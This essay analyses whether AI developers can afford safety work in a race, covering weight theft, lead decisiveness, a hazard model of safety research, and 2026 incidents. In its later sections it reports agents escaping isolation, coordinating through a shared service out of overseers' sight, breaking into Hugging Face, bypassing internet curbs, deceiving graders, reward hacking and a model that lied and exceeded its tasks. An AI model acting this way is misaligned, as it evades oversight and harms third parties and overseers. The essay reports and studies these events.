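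Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would help a follower far more, because the thief gets the finished model without doing any of the research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, the fifth of which would withstand the most determined attacks by a well-funded state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the companies could not reach four or five within a few months. A thief would still need chips to run the model and people able to improve it.

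Security work that delays a developer can therefore leave it with a longer lead on average. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead and has a 30 percent chance of losing its whole lead to theft. Its expected lead is 0.7 × 7, or 4.9 months. If a month of security work shortens the lead to six months but cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 months. These figures are invented, but the comparison applies to any safety work that also makes weights harder to steal, such as isolating the research environment.

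A leader that slows down also slows the rivals that copy it. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation is worth six months to Chinese companies, and American developers hold their new models back for an extra six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of new material to distill, and the gap may hardly change. This applies only to rivals that depend on the leader's released models. An American competitor with its own research keeps going, and a distiller can switch to that competitor's models. A developer that holds back alone therefore benefits much less than it would if all American developers held back.

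### When a lead of months is decisive

A lead is decisive when the leader can use it to make its position permanent before anyone catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's strict definition, which requires an advantage large enough for complete domination of the world. A company competing for customers would need a much smaller advantage. In either case, the leader needs a large enough difference in capability and enough time to act on it.

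Recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large difference in capability. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. At twice the speed, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead did before. If progress keeps accelerating, the difference in capability can grow without limit.

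A simple curve shows how. Suppose the leader's capability is 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of months left until the curve shoots up to infinity. A follower *L* months behind on the same curve has a capability of 1/(*s* + *L*). The leader is ahead by a factor of

$$\frac{s+L}{s} = 1 + \frac{L}{s}$$

With a lead of three months, the factor is 1.25 when *s* is 12, 4 when *s* is 1, and 31 when three days remain. No real quantity goes to infinity, and a shortage of chips or electricity would flatten the curve at some point. The later that happens, the larger the difference gets.

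A commenter on Krishnan's essay pointed out that a leader a million times ahead in capability may still be only a few months ahead in time. If the follower's system improves itself faster once it starts, the follower wins in the end unless the leader stops it, for instance by buying up the world's chips or sabotaging the follower's data centres. The time this takes matters as much as the size of the advantage. If the leader needs new factories or weapons, a three-month lead is far too short. If its system can disable the rival's computers by breaking into them, three months could be plenty. A delay of a few weeks might then decide the outcome, though it would hardly matter if the leader had to build factories or weapons first.

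The argument against a decisive lead is that new technology spreads before its owner can turn it into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study of earlier general-purpose technologies which concludes that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, since military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy that relies on this, accepting a lag in models while trying to get AI into factories, drones and robots sooner. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, nobody could assume the US would still control it.

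The commercial evidence from 2026 fits the diffusion case better. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. A lead of several months earned Anthropic a great deal of money without shutting out other developers. But that AI still needed people to direct most of its research, and the argument from self-improvement concerns AI that does not.

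Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to doubt that a lead of months would be decisive. Each new system may be only a little better than the last, in which case dominance would require a lead of many generations, for example one country at capability level 30 while its competitor is at level 15. A country that fears being left behind can steal the leader's model weights, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Finally, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would make a large lead possible, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems and so lose its advantage.

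### Copying an unsafe system's strategy

Being first matters less if careful developers control most of the world's resources. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that a safe system with most of the resources can copy any strategy an unsafe one uses to gain influence, such as earning money, building factories or doing research. If the assumption is true, the careful side should keep roughly the share of influence it started with.

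The alignment tax reduces that share. Suppose careful developers control 80 percent of all compute and a careless one controls 20 percent. If safeguards mean the careful side needs 24 percent more compute for everything it does, its 80 units do the work of 64.5, and its share of the work falls only to 76 percent. With a tax of 1,000 percent, the 80 units do the work of 7.3 and the share falls to 27 percent. The assumption can hold with ordinary safeguards but not with a prohibitive tax.

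The assumption also fails when copying takes too long. An unsafe system that disables the other side's computers has won before anyone can use the same strategy against it. Some strategies are useless to a safe system however quickly it copies them. An AI that doesn't care about people can release a pathogen or threaten to, but its opponents need living people and can't make an equivalent threat. An honest system can't match one that wins support by lying. Even if careful developers have most of the resources, they may not use them fully, because they compete with each other and their systems may have to wait for human approval. If the systems that everyone counted as safe turn out to be unsafe, their compute adds to the unsafe side's total instead.

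No single developer meets the condition, since even Google has only about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute. A careful company that relies on strategy stealing has to count on other careful companies and on governments, and the more of them there are, the less it matters which one leads.

### Whether racing pays if a lead may not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries should not race to build AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task, partly because they doubt that a lead would be decisive. In the usual case for racing, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because it raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control.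 They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs it is never worse than holding back. They say that only the order of the outcomes matters, and that no rival is certain to race regardless of what others do. They also leave open whether human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, and a mutual race makes extinction likely enough, holding back could be better even against a rival that races.

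## Estimating how much safety the compute buys

A month of delay is worthwhile only if the safety research that causes it makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely. Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute, delay and lead at least roughly. But as Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

Any figure for the hazard, the chance that people lose control of AI, has to start from somebody's judgement, because such a loss of control has never happened. Road engineers know how much seat belts help because they can compare crashes with and without them. Safety researchers can measure how often a model lies in a test, but no data connect a drop in that rate to a drop in the hazard.

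### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan assumes that safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects every later model. The hazard per month is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

where *F* is the capability of the best model. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which gives it more chances to do harm every month. The term *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step up in capability, since nobody fully knows a stronger model before it exists. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves both. A developer that slows down takes the same steps but spends longer at each level, so the benefit of slowing comes mostly from what it learns in the meantime.

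The stock grows at a rate that depends on the safety share *s*:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.086\,a\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

Here *a* is the productivity of safety research, which is 1 in the baseline. At a safety share of 5 percent, the bracket equals 1 and each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The first term in the bracket is learning that needs no compute of its own, such as studying models already in use. The second term has diminishing returns. Raising the share 20-fold, from 5 percent to 100 percent, multiplies learning by only 2.74.

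| Safety share | Speed of learning | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 15% | 1.37 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

The first few percent of compute therefore add the most safety. In the baseline, a developer that runs at full speed for 18 months with 5 percent of its compute on safety has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan calculates that the chance would be 93.5 percent if safety research were half as productive. A developer that uses its safety compute to serve customers instead also learns half as much about safety, so it has the same 93.5 percent risk.

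Taking extra safety compute from customers lowers the risk without causing any delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over those 18 months. If the developer also does more of the safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk is lower.

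### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The AI Futures Project also guesses that a rule capping each company's risk could lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. It gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard alignment is.

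Gan used the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent to estimate a productivity, treating the fall as the effect of a 12-month pause. The developer pauses at the start, keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety, and gains no new chips during the pause. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*) for a total hazard *H*, so a risk of 75 percent corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. A year of learning at 0.086 a month multiplies that hazard by 0.356, leaving 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a risk of 40 percent.

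The 8.3 percent a month is therefore an opinion about how much a year of delay would help, expressed as a monthly rate. Someone who thought the year would bring the risk down only to 60 percent would get 3.6 percent a month from the same calculation. The square root and the learning that needs no compute are also assumptions. The model is useful for working out what a view about safety research implies, but not for establishing whether the view is right.

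### What a limit on risk requires

The model is most useful for calculating the productivity needed to keep a given promise. Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies together, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12 months come from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan set the hazard limit so that, in the baseline, a developer that slows down just enough to stay under it is delayed by exactly 12 months. The limit is about 1.6 percent a month per company, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent.

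Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the limit, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research were less than 0.57 times (17.2 divided by 30) as productive as in the baseline, no plan could keep both promises.

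Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes all compute goes to safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none to build the next model.

### Learning first and catching up later

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay that comes close to this minimum. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months. It then follows the full-speed path a year late, which takes only an eighth of its quadrupled compute, as in the earlier example of a year without capability research. The other seven eighths stay on safety research until the path ends in month 30.

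This takes little compute because the developer keeps getting more chips while it waits. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, capability research in the second phase would need 25 percent of the compute. If compute doubled every 24 months, it would need 35 percent.

Learn-then-replay keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the baseline. At that productivity, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent at full speed. Gan compares the 8 percent with a 75 percent risk at full speed, but the 75 percent assumes baseline productivity, at which learn-then-replay would leave a 2 percent risk.

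This leaves customers with nothing for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value of five years of service, because AI services in the model are worth far more later on. A regulator who is confident that research is at least as productive as in the baseline could choose a milder version. In that version, the developer learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value, and the remaining risk is 8 percent.

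A company could hardly follow the full version alone. In the model, its compute keeps doubling every six months whatever it does, but a developer with no sales for 30 months would have to persuade investors to pay for the chips. If they refused and its compute stopped growing, half of its compute would have to go to capability research in the second phase. Because of diminishing returns, that would slow safety research in that phase by only about a fifth, so the year of learning would keep most of its value.

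### How the answer changes with other inputs

The next table shows how productive safety research would have to be, compared with the baseline, under different assumptions. The last two rows replace the 12 months of permitted delay in Gan's formulas with the seven- and three-month leads from the previous section.

| What changes | Needed by any plan | Needed by learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.57 | 0.69 |
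| Full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, with the limit lowered to match | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The full-speed path takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early safety knowledge does not apply to the final model | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Permitted delay is 7 months | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Permitted delay is 3 months | 0.82 | 1.11 |

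Many people think 75 percent is far too high an estimate of the risk. Gan cites one group of forecasters at 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The results in the second row stay the same at lower risks only because Gan tightens the limit as the risk falls. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent would probably accept a limit closer to the original one, which would be much easier to meet.

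Learn-then-replay fails with a lead of only three months, even at the baseline productivity. It also fails if half of the early knowledge stops being useful, because the policy relies on lessons from today's models to protect much stronger ones.

Slowing down can even raise the risk. If safety research taught developers nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models. Moving compute from customers to safety avoids this problem because it doesn't slow anything. Gan tried this in ten versions of the model, and it lowered the risk by 7 to 44 points, with 29 in the baseline. This wide range reflects how little anyone knows about how much safety compute reduces risk.

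### What automated researchers have achieved

Experiments don't depend on anyone's guess about catastrophe, but they measure something much narrower. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents from Anthropic try to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with users who are wrong, following disguised harmful requests, and seeking power.

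Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training the model on a single chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. The agents never saw the test questions. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

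The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had not been optimizing for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

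The comparison favored the agents, which tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Some of the agents' methods would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

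A second test was closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72 percent. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, hundreds of times fewer than some published training methods use. However, the 65 percent came from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was optimising for, and the audit covered only the ten faults, so the model could have others that nobody looked for.

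None of this took much compute by a frontier developer's standards. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 per fault, and 150 training runs of half an hour take 75 hours on one chip.

The experiments also don't show how safety improves with compute, because Chen and colleagues didn't vary compute systematically. They found that larger training sets didn't improve scores, which hints at diminishing returns but is far from an estimate that could replace the square root in Gan's model.

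### What holds safety research back

A developer that gives more chips to safety gets more safety only if its safety researchers were short of chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was. The AI Futures Project thinks that some kinds of safety research need a lot of compute, for experiments or for better monitoring of models in use. In one version of Gan's model, learning depends on the amount of safety compute as well as its share, so it speeds up as the developer buys chips. In that version, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 29.

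The agents' results suggest the opposite, at least for faults that researchers already know how to test for. Work on those faults was cheap, and the agents didn't lack ideas. They did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human researcher's idea to start from than when they chose their own direction. But they did need a good set of tests. When they worked towards only one test, their methods didn't carry over to others.

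Chips could become the limit again as models improve. A fault that appears within seconds in a short conversation is quick to study, but some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. If testing a method took two days instead of half an hour, testing 150 methods would take 96 times as long. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

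Others think time with strong models matters most. Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late, when smarter AIs can help with alignment and going too fast is most dangerous. This conflicts with learn-then-replay, which does the learning at the start.

Gan tested the disagreement with a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety. In the baseline, pausing right at the start is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. This holds even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. The best time moves to month 9 of the 18 only if half of the early knowledge also stops being useful, and even then waiting lowers the risk by just three percentage points compared with pausing at the start. Late pauses have a serious drawback because the developer already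 has a dangerous model in use, and by month 17 of the baseline a pause would raise the risk.

This may underrate the case for waiting. In the baseline, AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end of the path but doesn't make safety research any more productive. Gan never lets safety research productivity rise more than threefold. If AI helped both equally, stopping at the start would look much less attractive.

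The most serious objection is that compute may not help at all with the problems that matter most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if solutions exist and the AI agents doing it don't sabotage it, because much of alignment consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. The agents could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with an error that neither they nor human reviewers notice. The developer would then go ahead, believing the model was safe.

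More compute doesn't fix this, and could make it worse by producing convincing arguments faster than people can check them. If a developer believes its research has halved the hazard five times when it has done so only three times, the real hazard is four times its estimate, and the developer sees no reason to slow down.

There are already small signs of the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. But they warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring itself.

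Gan's limit on risk requires cutting the hazard to a fifty-seventh, which means removing about 98 percent of it. If more than 2 percent of the hazard comes from faults that nobody can measure, fixing every measurable fault is not enough, however many chips the developer uses. If the limit only required halving the hazard, fixing the measurable faults would be enough as long as they accounted for at least half of it.

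I think that is the most important difference between the two kinds of evidence. The agents' results make it likely that a developer can reduce known faults with little compute, perhaps without setting aside a large share for safety. They don't show how much of the hazard those faults account for, and a developer that spends heavily on safety is mostly hoping to reduce the rest of the hazard.

### Published results also help the rival

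If a developer publishes its safety research, its rival benefits without paying for it. Chen and colleagues released their code and tests, so any competitor can run the same kind of search for about $1,000 per fault plus the cost of the chips.

Whether this is bad for the careful developer depends on what it wants. Suppose two developers each have a total hazard of 0.5, which gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. The careful one does research that halves the hazard. If it keeps the results to itself, the chance falls to 53 percent. If it publishes them and the rival uses them, the chance falls to 39 percent. Publishing the results cuts the risk by more than twice as much, but the careful developer still pays for all the research.

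However, the rival may not use the results, especially if they would slow its models down or make them refuse more requests. It is more likely to adopt methods that also make its models more useful, which would help it compete. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies had to publish everything they did with their safety compute, they would have little reason to use it for secret capability research, since competitors would share the gains. But it also expects that companies would then keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the models people actually use.

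## Counting what the rival loses by skipping safety

The comparison of delays with leads assumed that a rival keeps all the time it saves by skipping safety, about 25 days if it moves a 5 percent safety budget into capability research. It keeps less if its models sell worse or cause damage that it has to stop and repair.

### Safety work that customers pay for

ChatGPT came out of alignment research. After its first training, a language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. To make GPT-3 answer instead, OpenAI had people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. It trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model would rank highly. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a far larger GPT-3 model, and OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT. A rival that skipped this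 work would have had a bigger model that fewer people wanted to use.

This kind of work matters even more for agents, because nobody watches every step they take. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers would make the same complaints, because a company that lets an agent work alone on its accounts needs to know that the agent will leave everything else alone and report truthfully.

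OpenAI also presents alignment as one of the improvements in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which agents faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Customers benefit because a well-behaved agent should less often trigger OpenAI's monitor, which can interrupt an agent that seems to be exceeding its authority.

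But OpenAI wrote this test while training Astra to respect such limits, after its agents had cheated in the same way. Astra may do worse on faults that nobody has thought to test. The improvement was also hard to keep. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI shelved the next version because it strayed from its tasks.

### Whether solving alignment wins the race

Some people who want their own country or company to win the race argue that winning is reason enough to spend more on alignment. Today's alignment methods rely on people judging a model's work, and people won't be able to judge the work of systems much more capable than they are. A developer with such a system could not show that the system would obey the law or its instructions. Customers, boards and governments would then refuse to let it run anything important. Suppose a careless developer finishes three months before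 a careful one but needs six more months to convince anyone that its system is safe. If the careful developer has its evidence ready when it finishes, it gets its system into use three months sooner.

This argument depends on people refusing, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI released Astra although its testers could not say whether it was safe. After OpenAI halted training in September, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A careless developer can also use an unaligned system for its own research, where it has no customers to convince.

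Even where customers do refuse, developers may fix only the faults that customers notice. A customer will notice an agent that deletes files, but probably not one that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks or harms somebody else. A customer who asks for help with a weapon won't see getting that help as a fault.

OpenAI protected its products with classifiers, automatic reviewers and protective instructions, but it did not apply the same protections to its internal tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during those tests. Developers have a reason to test without safeguards, because they want to know what a model can do. But this left OpenAI running a much less safe system in its laboratory than the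 one it gave customers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 12 May one of them left a note for the others in Artifactory, a service that supplied software to their test machines, and the agents came to use it as a message board. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know how far it went.

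That incident began on 4 July, when heavy use by the agents knocked out Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The tests contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for answers in other companies' systems. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. Many already had the answers they needed but carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them.

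Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and took several steps that slowed its research:

- It shut down the model mainly responsible, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, according to OpenAI (2026).
- It stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one.
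- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, which was 39 days after it traced the attack.

On 1 September some smaller experiments were still waiting. OpenAI had also moved staff to security and alignment.

OpenAI wrote of significant costs but gave no dollar total. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the two-week pause had left 100,000 chips idle, OpenAI would have lost about 34 million chip-hours, worth $67 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is much less than the $360 million or more that Anthropic probably spent on safety research in six months. The chips probably did other work during the pause, so the real loss was smaller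 still, and a developer that halts mainly loses time.

### The September halt and the shelved model

On 20 September an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. It was supposed to answer a question using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the service its machine used to look up internet addresses could still reach the internet, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

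OpenAI called this incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but its argument that the run was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. It permanently stopped training that model. By 25 September it had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

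During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the new flaws the agents found. More halts are likely. OpenAI expects to pause again, and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

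OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later, depending on the planned October date. The true delay may be shorter if GPT-6.2 is stronger than GPT-6.1 would have been.

### The halts in months

| What OpenAI held back | Length | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 14 days | 0.5 |
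| Its largest reinforcement learning run | up to 39 days | up to 1.3 |
| Training of its most capable models in September | 6 days, or 11 from the incident | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Its October release | 17 to 47 days | 0.6 to 1.5 |

These delays overlap, so adding all of them would count some days twice. The two general pauses add up to 20 days. The total is 50 days if we use the longest summer hold and count the September halt from the day of the incident. The halts therefore lasted about one to two times the 25 days that a rival saves by skipping safety.

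Gan's arrival formula gives a similar comparison. On an 18-month path, a developer that stops all capability research for the first 20 days finishes 7 days late, and one that stops for 50 days finishes 18 days late. One that keeps the safety budget finishes 16 days late. Both calculations overstate OpenAI's loss, because it continued smaller training runs and tests in August. They would understate the loss from a halt late in the path.

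The frequency of halts matters too, because they add up. If skipping safety led to 20 extra days of halts a year, a rival would lose its 25-day advantage in 15 months. If it led to 20 extra days every four years, the advantage would last five years.

The clearest case of a developer losing more than it saved by skipping safety is OpenAI's lack of monitoring on the hacking tests that led to the break-in. Its monitors already read the reasoning of agents in many other settings. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If those tests took 1 percent of research compute, monitoring them at the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI reports would have delayed its research by about half a day, compared with a pause of two weeks.

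That comparison relies on hindsight, since OpenAI did not know which unmonitored work would go wrong. Monitoring all research agents could delay work by about 11 days, as in the earlier example, which is still less than the two-week pause. But monitoring does not prevent every halt. In September the monitor raised an alert and OpenAI stopped work anyway.

### Break-ins at other developers

Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents. KTVU gives the dates on which they came to light:

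- On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude had broken into three organisations. It found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
- On 5 August, news came out that Meta's Muse had broken into another company. Meta blamed a faulty setup during security testing by an outside firm, which gave the model internet access.
- On 18 September, Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. It disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

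Investors don't seem to have minded the incidents much. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its listing until 2027. Days after its offering, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. The companies may still have lost some customers over the incidents, which the fundraising figures would not reflect.

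### What a careless rival would lose

All four companies spend money on safety, so their record does not show how often a company that spent nothing would fail. They also found their incidents partly because they looked. Anthropic probably would not have known about its three break-ins without checking old test runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. A developer that looked even less would record fewer incidents but might have more of them.

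The halts were also partly a choice. On 7 August OpenAI slowed Astra because of the model's hacking ability, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the government of the delay voluntarily. A careless rival might patch the hole and resume work the same day. The 20 to 50 days are therefore the time lost by a developer that takes a failure seriously.

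Some losses don't depend on how seriously the developer takes them. The outage on 4 July disrupted a service that OpenAI used for its research, and the company needed about four days to rebuild it. IT Brief New Zealand describes another OpenAI model that found some stuck programs and issued a command to kill every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, but a similar one could destroy days of a colleague's work.

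The rival probably loses more to cheating in training. During the run that contributed to the break-in, the model's attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test system became more common, and the training rewarded them. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original and earned a high reward. A developer that doesn't check for this uses its chips to teach models to cheat, and may mistake the result for a better programmer. The rival that saved 5 units by skipping safety has 55 for capability research. If it wastes 5 of those, or 9 percent, on such training, its advantage is gone. Nobody has published a figure for how much compute developers lose this way.

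Punishment by outsiders is harder to predict. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said that he saw no malicious intent. Counting only the careless developer's delay also leaves out harm to others, such as the break-in that Hugging Face had to clean up even though it was not at fault.

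Political pressure can even favour developers that don't look for problems. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they keep their past promises to pause AI development if they could not control it. Sanders threatened action by the Senate in the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. All three companies had reported break-ins by then. Sanders did not write to Google, which had not yet disclosed its own.

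Regulators have acted against a company with a weaker reputation for safety when the harm was easy to see. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Anyone could find those images online. But if an AI agent breaks into a server, probably only the developer or the victim will find the traces, so a developer that does not look may never face a ban for it.

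## Predicting how the rival responds to restraint

The comparison of delays with leads held the rival's speed fixed, but a real rival would probably react to what the careful developer does. If the leader slows down, the rival might relax because it has less ground to make up, or push harder because it has a better chance of taking the lead.

Economists use game theory to predict how a rival will react. They specify the players, what each can choose and what each gains or loses. Then they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The predictions depend heavily on what the players can see and who suffers if something goes wrong.

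### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest models of a race between developers. Each developer has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so each increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The developer with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A developer gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another developer wins without one, where *e* is the enmity between developers. When *e* is 1, a developer considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

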